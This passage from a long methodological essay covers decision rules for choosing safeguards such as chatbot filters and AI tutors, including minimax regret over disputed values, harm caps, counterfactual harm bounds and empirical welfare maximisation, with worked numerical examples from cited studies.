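If people's weights fall on both sides of the break-even point, one possibility is to treat each weight as if it were a state of nature and choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the members of a school committee would give practice anywhere from 10% to 50% of the weight. Compared with no AI, the unguarded tutor is worth $65w - 17$, where $w$ is the weight on practice. This is −10.5 at the lowest weight and +15.5 at the highest. The largest regret is therefore 10.5 for the unguarded tutor and 15.5 for no AI, so the committee picks the unguarded tutor.

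This compromise depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, although it looks fair. A member who gives practice 10% of the weight thinks a 1% change in exam scores matters nine times as much as a 1% change in practice scores, while a member who gives it 50% thinks they matter equally. We can express the same opinions by measuring everything in exam gains, or in practice gains, instead of making the weights add up to one.

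| What one unit of welfare means | Largest regret, unguarded tutor | Largest regret, no AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to one | 10.5 | 15.5 | Unguarded tutor |
| A 1% gain in exam scores | 11.7 | 31 | Unguarded tutor |
| A 1% gain in practice scores | 105 | 31 | No AI |

Each member would make the same choice in every row, but changing the scale changes the size of one member's regret relative to another's, and minimax regret depends on that comparison. The committee needs a common unit to say that one member loses more than another, but the members disagree about how many practice marks an exam mark is worth.

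The committee could look for a unit that its members value alike. For example, it could ask each member how many hours of extra lessons would make up for getting the option they like less, then choose the option that minimises the largest number of hours. This assumes that an hour of lessons matters about equally to everyone, which is debatable but easy to discuss. Without such a unit, someone can reverse the result of minimax regret over weights by changing the scale.

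### Climate policy as a precedent

Economists have already tried this approach on a long-running dispute in climate policy. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage later, so the best policy depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits. In a standard formula, the rate is

$$\delta = \rho + \eta g,$$

where $g$ is the future growth rate of consumption, $\rho$ is how much less the planner cares about later generations simply because they come later, and $\eta$ reflects how much the planner cares about inequality between richer and poorer generations. Growth is a question of fact, while $\rho$ and $\eta$ are value judgements. Two well-known economists, Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, reached very different recommendations on climate policy largely because Stern set $\rho$ at 0.1% and Nordhaus at 3%.

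In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) used seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, instead of picking one. They combined each rate with each of six climate models and treated the 42 pairs as possible states of the world. They then compared 43 policies: the best policy for each pair, plus a policy of doing nothing about emissions. In all nine versions of their cost and damage assumptions, the minimax-regret policy was one designed for a 2% rate.

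Scale is a problem here too. DeCanio and colleagues measure regret as a percentage of the present value of all future world output, which makes mistakes look much larger when the discount rate is low. With one of the climate models, doing nothing has a regret of 38.5% if the right discount rate is 1% and 0.28% if it is 5%.

Their tables allow a rough check of how much this matters. With the same climate model and only two rates, 1% and 5%, the policy designed for 5% has a regret of 2.63 if 1% is right, and the policy designed for 1% has a regret of 0.29 if 5% is right. The first regret is about nine times the second. Dividing each regret by the lowest cost that any policy could achieve at that rate (3.51 at 1% and 0.51 at 5%) gives 0.75 and 0.57. The low-rate policy still has the smaller regret, but the ratio is now only about four to three. So their preference for a low rate doesn't come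 purely from the scale, though the scale makes it look stronger.

### Is a disputed value an unknown fact?

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski has society specify the welfare function and researchers specify the state space, so a disputed weight doesn't belong in the state space. Yet he and his co-authors put the discount rate in the state space, and Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, still considers minimax regret reasonable when some of the uncertainty is about values.

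DeCanio and colleagues see this as only a modest step if the planner wants to follow the public's preferences but doesn't know them. The planner is then uncertain about a fact, and a survey could reduce that uncertainty. They admit that it is a bigger step if everyone knows the preferences and they conflict. Some people might then say that no single planner can represent the public and that the matter belongs to politics. DeCanio and colleagues still recommend minimax regret, arguing that people with incompatible values may accept a policy that limits how far anyone is from the option they consider best.

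This argument has some merit, but it is weaker when people disagree about values than when a fact is unknown. If the school doesn't know how often a tutor makes mistakes, only one error rate is true, so only the regret at that rate will occur. If parents disagree about exams, all the regrets occur at once, because each parent has to live with the decision. It then matters how many parents hold each view, but minimax regret doesn't take this into account. It gives the same answer whether 90 parents want a 10% weight and ten want 50%, or the other way round. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since only the most extreme weights affect the result.

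Minimax regret over values seems a reasonable way to propose a compromise once the parties have agreed on a common unit and on which views to include. It is harder to defend when an analyst calculates it for people who have agreed on neither.

Separating out the factual part of the dispute first would help. Practice scores measure how well students do with AI, and exam scores measure how well they do alone. A parent who expects students to have AI for almost everything they do as adults will give practice scores a high weight. Another parent with the same values may expect students to need their own skills to catch the AI's mistakes, and so give practice scores a low weight. These parents disagree about the future, and evidence could narrow that disagreement. The school could list the different futures as states of nature and use "weight" only for whatever disagreement remains.

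Voting is an alternative, although a majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, works out what a planner can learn from a vote when the aim is the highest average welfare. Suppose everyone's welfare under the current filter is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 60% vote for a new filter. Those in favour would get between 0.7 and 1 from it, and those against would get between 0 and 0.7. Average welfare under the new filter would be between 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. Keeping the old filter could lose up to 0.18 in average welfare, and switching could lose up to 0.28, so the minimax-regret choice is to keep the old filter even though a majority voted against it.

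In general, the new option needs a share of the vote larger than the average welfare under the existing one. If average welfare under the current filter were only 0.3, a vote of 31% would be enough to replace it. The rule is appealing because people who are already well off have more to lose from a change. But it needs a measure of welfare that is comparable between people, and it assumes that voters know which option is better for them, which the Turkish students did not. Those with the unguarded tutor did worse in the exam without realising it, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

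### Caps on harm

People who can't agree on a weight may still agree that some losses are unacceptable. They can set a cap on the harm and choose the best option within it. If the school decides that a tutor must not lower exam scores by more than 3 points, it would rule out the unguarded tutor, which lowered them by an estimated 5.4. The guarded tutor would be the best remaining option because of its large practice gain.

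The school also has to decide how sure it needs to be. The 95% interval for the guarded tutor's exam effect extends to a loss of 3.1 points, so the tutor would fail by a tenth of a point if the school required the whole interval to fall within the cap. This stricter requirement has the same drawback as a significance test, because even a harmless tutor will often fail in a small trial, and students will miss the benefit. If the school applies the cap only to the estimate, it will more often accept a tutor whose true harm exceeds the cap. Deciding how much certainty to require is another judgement about how to weigh benefits against harms, so a cap doesn't fully resolve the original dispute.

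Under a cap, losses below the limit also have no effect on the choice. A tutor that lowered exam scores by 2.9 points would beat one that didn't lower them at all if its gain in practice scores were a tenth of a point larger. Few people value exams this way. The method fits best where there is a real threshold, such as a legal limit or a pass mark.

### Setting the exchange rate before the launch

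Technology companies face conflicts between outcomes when they test product changes. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, describe a method for experiments in Amazon's supply chain, where a new policy might raise revenue but require more investment. Teams used to assess each measure separately, largely by statistical significance, and then had trouble agreeing on whether to launch a policy.

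Under the new method, experimenters and managers state how much of one measure they would trade for another. In one example, they value a unit of extra profit as much as ten units of extra revenue. The software combines the experiment's results with evidence from similar past experiments and recommends launching the policy or rolling it back, whichever has the lower expected loss.

(Anyone who copies the formula should check one detail. It counts the benefit as a gain from launching and again as a loss from rolling back. A policy therefore passes once its benefit exceeds half the extra cost of launching it, rather than the full cost.)

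The chatbot company could do the same for its filters. Before the trial, it might declare that one harmful answer counts as much as 40 false blocks. If the strict filter then produces three fewer harmful answers than the light one but 90 more false blocks, the strict filter wins, because three harmful answers count as much as 120 false blocks. At a rate of 25 false blocks per harmful answer, the light filter would have won. The company could also publish the break-even rate, which is 30, for readers who disagree with its choice. Fixing the rate in advance also stops managers from choosing whichever rate favours the filter they already wanted.

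An exchange rate is clearer than a percentage weight because it specifies the two things being traded. Amazon's managers all work for one company and can express most of their goals in money, but a chatbot's harmful answers may affect people outside the company that developed it, who had no part in setting the rate. If the developer publishes its rate, those people or a regulator have a chance to challenge it before the launch.

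Ng and Imbens add that experimenters can create a "guardrail" for a measure by giving it a much larger weight. If the school counted each exam mark as 100 practice marks, the guarded tutor's estimated loss of 0.4 exam marks would count as 40 practice marks. That would outweigh its gain of 36.1 practice marks, and the school would reject it. The standard error of the exam effect is 1.3 marks, so the decision would depend almost entirely on chance variation in exam scores. By contrast, the tutor would pass a 3-point cap applied to the estimate.

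### Welfare that depends on who benefits

Every welfare function so far has used averages, which count a mark gained by a weak student the same as one gained by a strong student. An equality-minded welfare function gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose that with one tutor, half the students score 20 and half score 60, while with another tutor everyone scores 38. The first tutor has the higher average, 40. But if the bottom half of the students counts for three-quarters of the total and the top half for a quarter, the weighted average is 30 for the first tutor and 38 for the second.

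A randomised trial can help with this kind of choice because it shows how outcomes are spread within each arm. It does not show which individuals an option harmed, and an average can hide such harm. In the Turkish trial, both tutors narrowed the gap between students during practice, but neither had a significant effect on the gap in the exam. Someone who cares about equality would therefore have a stronger reason to support AI in practice sessions, but little reason to change their view of its effect on exams.

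Another way to protect people who are badly off is to maximise a quantile of outcomes, such as the 10th percentile, which is the level that a tenth of people fall at or below. However, this goal can make trial data useless under minimax regret. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) shows that, when outcomes lie between 0 and 1, every decision rule for an ordinary two-arm trial has a largest regret of 1, the highest possible. A company that ignored its trial would do as well by this criterion as one that studied it carefully.

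The reason is that a quantile can jump when the success rate changes only slightly. Suppose we use the median and score each user 1 if things go well and 0 if they don't. If one filter works for 50.1% of users and another for 49.8%, their medians are 1 and 0. The company can hardly tell them apart from a trial with 50 users on each filter, so it picks the better one only about 51% of the time. Over all the trials it might have run, just under half of users would have a good outcome, so the median is 0 when it could have been 1. A bigger trial doesn't remove the problem, because the two success rates could be even closer.

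When the company already knows the quantile for its existing filter and tests only a new one, the trial data still don't affect the choice under minimax regret. The company keeps the existing filter if its quantile is above 0.5 and replaces it if below 0.5.

These results depend partly on how Guggenberger and colleagues define regret. They take the quantile over all users and all possible trials at once. They describe an alternative, which takes the quantile within each trial and then averages over trials. Under that alternative, the company's regret in the example would be about 0.5, since it picks the right filter about half the time, but worst-case regret would still not shrink as the trial grew.

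A company that wants to protect its worst-off users would do better to maximise the average outcome among the worst-off tenth. This average has no sudden jumps. When outcomes are 0 or 1, changing a filter's success rate by one percentage point changes the average by at most ten points. The company would need a larger trial than for an ordinary average, but the extra users would reduce its largest regret.

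## Is a safeguard acceptable if it helps on average but harms some people?

Suppose the chatbot company runs a very large randomised trial of a new filter. Conversations go well for 60% of users under the old filter and for 70% under the new one. The new filter might help 10% of users and make no difference to the rest. Or it might help 40% and make things worse for 30%, because it stops dangerous answers to teenagers but also refuses nurses. The averages are the same, but the filter is harder to justify in the second case. The company cannot tell which case it faces, even from a perfect trial, because nobody sees how a user would have fared under the other filter.

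*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses a much-debated example in which a drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. The drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. A welfare function based on average survival treats the two groups alike, yet few people would object to giving women the drug first if supplies were short.

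### Bounds on the harm rate

The harm rate of an option is the share of people who receive it and do worse than they would have done under the status quo. For the new filter to harm a user, the user must do well under the old filter and badly under the new one. Only 30% of users do badly under the new filter, so the harm rate cannot exceed 30%. It could also be zero. If $p_0$ is the success rate of the old filter and $p_1$ that of the new one,

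$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{harm rate} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these are the tightest limits the two success rates allow. More users would give the company better estimates of the 60% and the 70%, but the range from 0 to 30% would remain. Statisticians call this partial identification, because even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow the answer to a range.

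Information about users can narrow the range of possible harm rates further. Suppose half of the users are health professionals, whose success rate falls from 90% to 80%, while the rate for everyone else rises from 30% to 60%. The overall success rates are still 60% and 70%. But the change must harm between 10% and 20% of the professionals and between 0% and 30% of the other users, so the overall harm rate is between 5% and 25%. If the company left the professionals on the old filter, the new one could still harm up to 30% of the other users.

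Replaying conversations through both filters can sometimes give a software company a much tighter upper limit on the share of users who lose. If the filters make the same decisions throughout a conversation, switching would not have changed it. Suppose they differ for only 16% of users. The users who gain and those who lose then total at most 16%, and the gainers outnumber the losers by 10 percentage points, so at most 3% can lose. This calculation fails if the filter also affects what people ask, for example because they have learned to expect refusals.

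### A heavier penalty for harm

One response is to choose a welfare function that penalises harm more than it rewards an equal benefit. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) motivate this approach with the medical principle "do no harm" in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. Many doctors would consider it worse to kill a patient with a drug than to let one die by withholding it. An ordinary welfare function cannot fully express this preference, because it gives the same score to a patient the drug killed and one who would have died anyway.

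Let each user who gains from the new filter count as 1 and each user who loses count as $-r$, and let $h$ be the harm rate. The gainers exceed the losers by 10 points, so the welfare gain from switching is

$$(0.10 + h) - r h = 0.10 - (r-1)h.$$

If $r = 1$, the result does not depend on the unknown harm rate $h$, and the trial shows a gain of 0.10. If $r = 1.5$, the result ranges from a gain of 0.10 when $h$ is 0 to a loss of 0.05 when $h$ is 30%, so the trial cannot show whether switching is an improvement.

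Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all the harm rates that fit the data. The loss has to be relative to something, and they consider three comparisons. With $r = 1.5$, these give different results:

| Loss compared with | Largest loss from switching | Largest loss from keeping the old filter | Choice | Largest $r$ at which the company switches |
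|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter for everyone | 0.05 | 0 | Keep | 1.33 |
| Best choice if $h$ were known | 0.05 | 0.10 | Switch | 1.67 |
| New filter for everyone | 0 | 0.10 | Switch | No limit |

Minimax regret (the middle row) seems the most defensible of the three, because each of the others starts by treating one of the options as the standard.

The choice of penalty also matters in practice. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had a diagnostic catheter passed through the heart into the artery to the lungs. The procedure raised deaths within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average, but it may save some patients. A rule that weighted benefit and harm equally would harm at most about 6% of patients, but could deny a useful procedure to more than 18%. Heavier penalties for harm led to rules that gave almost nobody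 the catheter. Those rules could deny a useful procedure to up to 25% of patients, and they had a higher estimated death rate than the equal-weight rule.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that such penalties can produce absurd advice. Suppose a player must use one of two guns. The first, which is the status quo, kills one time in six, and the second kills one time in seven. The rule counts a life saved by switching half as much as a life lost by switching. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves the player 14.3% of the time and kills the player 11.9% of the time. Half of 14.3 is less than 11.9, so the rule recommends the first gun, which is deadlier.

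Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that rejecting an option that helps on average can seem reasonable when the same numbers are applied to another setting. Suppose cash bail would prevent 14% of arrested people from being arrested again before trial but would cause another 12% to be arrested again. A judge might reasonably prefer to release people without bail. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they are defined over both what happened and what would have happened under the other option.

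This answers the objection that the preference is incoherent, but a coherent preference can still be a bad one. The bail example is persuasive because demanding bail is coercive. A company that wants to penalise harm from a new filter more heavily than harm from the old one needs a similar reason, and it isn't enough that the old filter came first.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, so a safeguard can also appear to harm people by chance. Suppose every user has a 60% chance of a good conversation, and luck alone decides who gets one. If the company replaced its filter with an identical copy and chance decided the outcomes again, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of users would go from a good conversation to a bad one and count as "harmed". Gelman and Mikhaeil propose comparing each person's chances under the two options instead of single outcomes. Koch and colleagues object that this breaks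 one of the axioms and removes the extra penalty for harm. For a filter, though, comparing chances seems right, because people have little reason to complain about a change that leaves their chances the same.

### A cap on the harm rate

The company could instead set a limit, such as 2.5%, on the share of users who lose from the change. This limit counts individuals, whereas the cap on exam losses in the tutoring example limited a fall in the average. Since up to 30% of users might lose from the new filter, the company could give it to only some users.

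Giving the safeguard to a random 2.5% of users would always meet the cap, but it would lose most of the benefit. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes a better way to choose the users. The method starts from a randomised trial with a yes-or-no outcome and uses people's characteristics to decide who gets the new option.

The method uses part of the trial data to train a model that predicts each person's chance of a good outcome under each option, based on their characteristics. The predictions give an expected gain and a worst-case harm rate for people with those characteristics. The method then ranks people by expected gain divided by worst-case harm rate, highest first.

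The company uses the rest of the data to check how far down this ranking it can safely go. Nobody can observe which users the new filter harmed, so the method flags every user the change might harm. These are the users who did badly on the new filter, since they might have done well on the old one, and the users who did well on the old filter, since they might have done badly on the new one. The flags cover everyone the change would harm, along with many people it would not.

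To reduce false alarms, the method checks each kind of user in whichever arm should produce fewer flags. Jin and Egami call this selective calibration. If 60% of a group do well on the old filter and 70% on the new one, the method would flag 60% in the old arm and 30% in the new arm, so it would use the new arm. If the success rates were 10% and 30%, it would flag 10% in the old arm and 70% in the new arm, so it would use the old arm.

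The method then computes a p-value for each new user by counting the flagged users who rank at least as high, adding one, and dividing by one plus the number of users in the check. With 199 users in the check and four flagged users ranking as high or higher, the p-value is 5/200, or 2.5%. This is within the cap, so the new user gets the new filter if the model also predicts a gain. With five such flagged users, the p-value would be 3%, and the new user would stay on the old filter.

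The cap holds because the new user is, in effect, a random draw from a pool of 200 similar people. Someone the filter would harm can receive it only if they rank among the top five flagged people in that pool, and the chance of drawing one of those five is at most 5/200. Bad predictions make the method less useful, but the cap still holds. Like a bound on regret, the cap holds only on average over repeated trials, so an unlucky trial can lead to a higher harm rate.

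Very small trials don't work here because with fewer than 39 users in the check, the p-value can never be as low as 2.5%, so nobody would get the new filter. A cap of 0.1% would require at least 999 users in the check, in addition to those used to train the model.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami tested their method on data from an experiment in which people chatted with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model tried to talk a randomly chosen group out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the rest. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

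This AI intervention was meant to change people's beliefs, not to act as a safeguard. But it raises the same statistical problem, because the conversation helped on average and may have backfired for some people.

Jin and Egami counted an outcome as good if a participant's belief score ended below 50. They used 40% of the participants to train the model, 40% for the check and the remaining 667 people as a test group, and set the cap at 2.5%. In the test group, 27.4% of those who had the persuasive conversation ended below 50, compared with 10.0% of the others. These two figures alone allow a harm rate as high as 10%. Using participants' characteristics, including their initial beliefs, politics and trust in AI, lowered the estimated upper limit to 3.9%.

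| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People treated | Estimated upper limit on harm rate | Estimated share ending below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| People chosen by the method | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The method treated 91% of the test group and kept about 89% of the average benefit. It mainly chose people with firm beliefs, for whom the predicted gain was large compared with the possible harm. Familiarity with AI made little difference.

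The cap left out 62 people. This spared at most about ten of them from harm, but about 13 fewer people ended below 50. On these estimates, the cap is worthwhile only for someone who counts a harm as at least 2.4 times as important as an equal benefit. If fewer than ten of the 62 would have been harmed, that ratio would have to be higher. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about one percentage point on each of the two positive harm limits.

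A chatbot company could apply the same steps to a strict filter, with the light filter as the status quo. It would need a randomised trial, a yes-or-no outcome and some information about its users. Several problems would remain:

- The method counts only what happens to the user. If a user gets help with poisoning someone else, the victim's outcome does not appear in the data.
- New users must resemble those in the trial. Jin and Egami show how to reweight the data if the mix of users changes, but this does not help if people learn to evade the filter.
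- An overall cap can hide a badly affected group. A harm rate of 2.5% could mean that a quarter of the users in a group making up a tenth of the total do worse. Running the check separately within each group prevents this, but requires more data.

### Does the cap protect a bad status quo?

A measure of harm relative to the status quo leaves out the harm that the status quo already does. In the example of the two filters, between 10% and 40% of users do badly under the old filter and would do well under the new one. The harm to these users does not count towards the cap, because the company would cause it by keeping the old filter.

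Replacing the old filter with the new one would harm between 0% and 30% of users. If the new filter were already in place, going back to the old one would harm between 10% and 40%. With a 5% cap on the worst case, the company could not make either change for all its users, so it would keep whichever filter it launched first.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that if the outcome is death, a policy of this kind will in general let more people die than one that minimises deaths. They add that no one can check how many people such a policy harmed, even afterwards. They propose instead to call a treatment harmful when it worsens the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics. By that definition, the new filter would be harmful to the health professionals in the earlier example but not to the other users, and a trial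 could show both.

Scauda and colleagues reply that harm is always relative to a baseline. They allow the baseline to be any policy already in use, including one that gives different people different options. This explains why there must be a baseline, but not why the current policy deserves special protection. More usefully, Ben-Michael and colleagues answer that a decision maker can reverse the asymmetry, either by penalising missed benefits more than harms or by capping missed benefits and then minimising harm.

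The best reason to protect the status quo is that people rely on it. A nurse who has built a workflow around a chatbot is worse off when a new filter starts refusing routine questions, and may have had no say in the change. This reason is strong for an established product but weak for one that launched last month. It also supports giving users notice and a way to appeal as much as it supports keeping the old filter.

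Scauda and colleagues suggest using the harm rate less drastically, to decide who should get a new option first. They too rank groups by expected gain per unit of worst-case harm. A company could introduce its filter in that order and watch for complaints, instead of permanently denying it to everyone below a cut-off.

A series of changes can also leave most people worse off, even if each change helps at least as many people as it harms, because each one is compared with the latest status quo and not with the starting point. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with tuberculosis treatments. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who judged each switch by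 the number of patients helped and harmed could move patients from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most of them worse off than if they had not been treated. This can happen because the count ignores how much each patient gains or loses.

Even with yes-or-no outcomes, small harms can add up. If a company updates its filter ten times and each update leaves at most 2.5% of users worse off than the previous version did, up to 25% of users could end up worse off than at the start. The company can prevent this by comparing every update with the same baseline version, though it would have to keep that version running for some users in each trial.

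## Should every user get the same safeguard?

In the earlier example, a new filter made things worse for health professionals and better for everyone else. The company could instead give each group the filter that suits it. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed empirical welfare maximisation, a method for choosing this kind of assignment rule from trial data. The company lists the rules it would be willing to use for deciding which users get which filter, estimates from the trial how much welfare each rule would produce, and adopts the one with the highest estimate.

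### From a trial to a rule

Suppose the chatbot company gives every user a risk score from 1 to 10, based on their past use of the product. It is considering rules that apply the strict filter to users who score at or above some cutoff and the light filter to everyone else. There are 11 such rules, including strict for everyone and strict for nobody.

The company tosses a coin to decide which filter each of ten invented users gets. As before, it scores each outcome 1 (good) or 0 (bad).

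| Risk score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Light | Strict | Light | Strict | Light | Light | Strict | Strict | Light | Strict |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each filter worked for three of its five users, so comparing averages shows no difference. But the strict filter worked for all three high-risk users who had it and neither of the two low-risk users.

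To estimate the welfare of a rule, the company uses only the users who got the filter that the rule would give them. It divides each of their outcomes by the probability of getting that filter. Here the probability is 1/2, so each outcome counts double. If only one user in four had received the strict filter, each of them would represent four users. The company then adds up the results and divides by the total number of users in the trial.

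In symbols, let $G$ be the set of scores that get the strict filter under a rule. For user $i$, let $Y_i$ be the outcome, $X_i$ the risk score, and $D_i$ equal 1 for the strict filter and 0 for the light one. The probability of getting the strict filter, $e(X_i)$, is the propensity score. The estimated welfare of the rule is

$$W_n(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{Y_i D_i}{e(X_i)}\,1\{X_i \in G\} + \frac{Y_i(1-D_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\,1\{X_i \notin G\}\right],$$

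where $1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The chosen rule is the $G$ with the largest $W_n(G)$.

One rule turns on the strict filter at scores of 7 and above. Seven users had the filter this rule would give them (all except those with scores of 2, 4 and 9), and things went well for six. The rule's estimate is 6 × 2 / 10 = 1.2, the highest of the 11 rules.

(This calculation requires a trial in which the company knows the probabilities. If users had picked their own filters, the company would have to estimate them.)

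### Why recoding the outcomes can change the rule

An average of 1.2 is impossible when no outcome can exceed 1. The estimate is too high because the coin tosses happened to give seven users the safeguard this rule would choose, when five would be typical. Such imbalances shrink in large trials, but in small ones they can determine which rule scores best.

Suppose an analyst scores a good outcome 0 and a bad outcome −1, instead of 1 and 0. This subtracts 1 from every score, so it expresses the same preferences, but it changes the choice.

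| Strict filter for scores of | Users who match the rule | Good outcomes among them | Estimate, scored 1 and 0 | Estimate, scored 0 and −1 | Estimate after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and above (everyone) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 and above | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 and above | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 7 and above | 7 | 6 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.36 |
| 9 and above | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
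| Nobody | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

With the second scoring, the best cutoff is 5. Adding a constant to every outcome raises the estimate more for a rule that happens to match more users, so an analyst could change which cutoff looks best by choosing how to code the outcome. Multiplying every outcome by a positive number doesn't change which cutoff looks best, because it scales all the estimates by the same factor.

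The working-paper version, *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017), fixes this by first subtracting the trial's average outcome from every outcome. The average here is 0.6, so a good outcome becomes 0.4 and a bad one −0.6 under either scoring. The company then chooses the cutoff of 5. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's simulations, the adjusted method never did much worse than the original and did much better when average outcomes were far from zero.

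### The price of a complicated rule

The company might want to use other information besides a risk score, such as the user's age, occupation and the topic of the conversation. A more detailed rule can suit users better, but it can also fit chance patterns in the trial data.

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove a limit on the regret of the chosen rule compared with the best rule on the list:

$$\text{largest regret} \le C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}.$$

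The limit scales with $M$, the width of the range of possible outcomes. $\kappa$ is the smallest probability with which any kind of user gets either filter. If some kinds of user almost never get one of the filters, the few who do are weighted very heavily, which makes the estimates erratic. $n$ is the number of users, and $C$ is a fixed constant.

The remaining term, $v$, is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the list of rules is. It is the largest number of users that the rules can divide in every possible way. If two users have scores of 4 and 8, a rule that is strict above a cutoff can give the strict filter to both, to neither, or only to the second, but never only to the first. A list of such rules therefore has a VC dimension of 1. If the company also allowed rules that are strict below a cutoff, the VC dimension would be 2. For rules based on a weighted sum of $d$ characteristics,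 it is $d+1$.

Moving from one cutoff on a risk score to a weighted sum of nine characteristics raises $v$ from 1 to 10, so the company needs ten times as many users for the same guarantee. Halving the limit takes four times as many users. Giving the strict filter to a tenth of users instead of half makes the limit five times as large. The formula is more useful for such comparisons than for choosing an exact trial size, because it has to cover every possible pattern of outcomes.

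The chosen rule has the highest estimated welfare, so it can be worse than the best rule only if its estimate is too high or the best rule's estimate is too low. The welfare gap between the two rules is at most the sum of those two errors, and so at most twice the largest error for any rule on the list. A longer list gives more chances for a large error.

Kitagawa and Tetenov also show that, without further assumptions, no other method can make worst-case regret shrink faster than $\sqrt{v/n}$. This regret can shrink faster if the list contains the ideal rule and there are few users for whom the filters work about equally well, because mistakes then become rare.

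The best rule on the list may still be a poor one, but allowing every possible rule removes the guarantee. Stoye showed that if a characteristic varies continuously and its relation to the effect can take any shape, the largest regret doesn't fall as the trial grows. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018) note in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* that tossing a coin for each person is a minimax-regret rule in that setting. Even a company willing to deploy a complicated rule therefore needs to restrict the rules it considers.

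### Job training in the United States

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to a randomised study of the Job Training Partnership Act, an American programme that offered training and help finding work. The data cover 11,204 adults, of whom two-thirds were eligible for the programme. The outcome was earnings over the next 30 months, and the rules could use a person's earnings in the previous year and years of education.

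The paper compares two lists of rules, one with a separate cutoff for each of two characteristics and the other with a single cutoff on a weighted sum of them. It also tests the more common approach of predicting each person's benefit by regression and treating everyone predicted to benefit. The table shows the share of people each rule would treat and the estimated gain per person in the population, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them. The last two columns subtract the programme's average cost of $774 for each person assigned to it.

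| Rule | Share treated | Gain | Share treated, after cost | Gain, after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 ($513 to $1,801) | 100% | $385 (−$259 to $1,028) |
| Two cutoffs | 93% | $1,277 ($519 to $2,034) | 83% | $687 (−$71 to $1,445) |
| Weighted sum | 90% | $1,408 ($592 to $2,225) | 90% | $712 (−$107 to $1,532) |
| Linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Flexible regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

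The weighted sum appears to add $251 per person to the gain from treating everyone, but the intervals are far wider than that. The flexible regression has the highest estimates, but it produces a patchwork of eligible and ineligible combinations that, as Kitagawa and Tetenov point out, would be hard to use in public policy.

Even with data on more than 11,000 people, it is unclear whether the rule should favour those with low or high previous earnings. The weighted sum favoured people with low previous earnings, while the linear regression predicted larger benefits for people with high ones. *Stochastic treatment choice with empirical welfare updating* (Kitagawa, Lopez and Rowley, 2022) analysed the same study with a method that gives each person a probability of treatment. The resulting rule was more likely to treat people with high previous earnings and little education, and it treated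 a smaller share of the population. If a company gets a surprising assignment rule from a few hundred users, that rule is likely to be at least as fragile.

### The rule that looks best

In the ten-user example, the best cutoff's estimate is 0.40 above the trial average of 0.6, a success rate of 100%. That rate is not believable, because the company picked this cutoff for its high estimate, and an estimate can be high partly by luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

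Suppose the two filters work equally well for every user, so that no cutoff is better than any other. By a rough calculation, in a trial of ten users with six good outcomes, the best-looking cutoff will still appear, on average, about 20 percentage points better than the trial average. With 1,000 users and a cutoff possible at every score, this false advantage shrinks to about 2 points, which is still as large as many real differences between filters.

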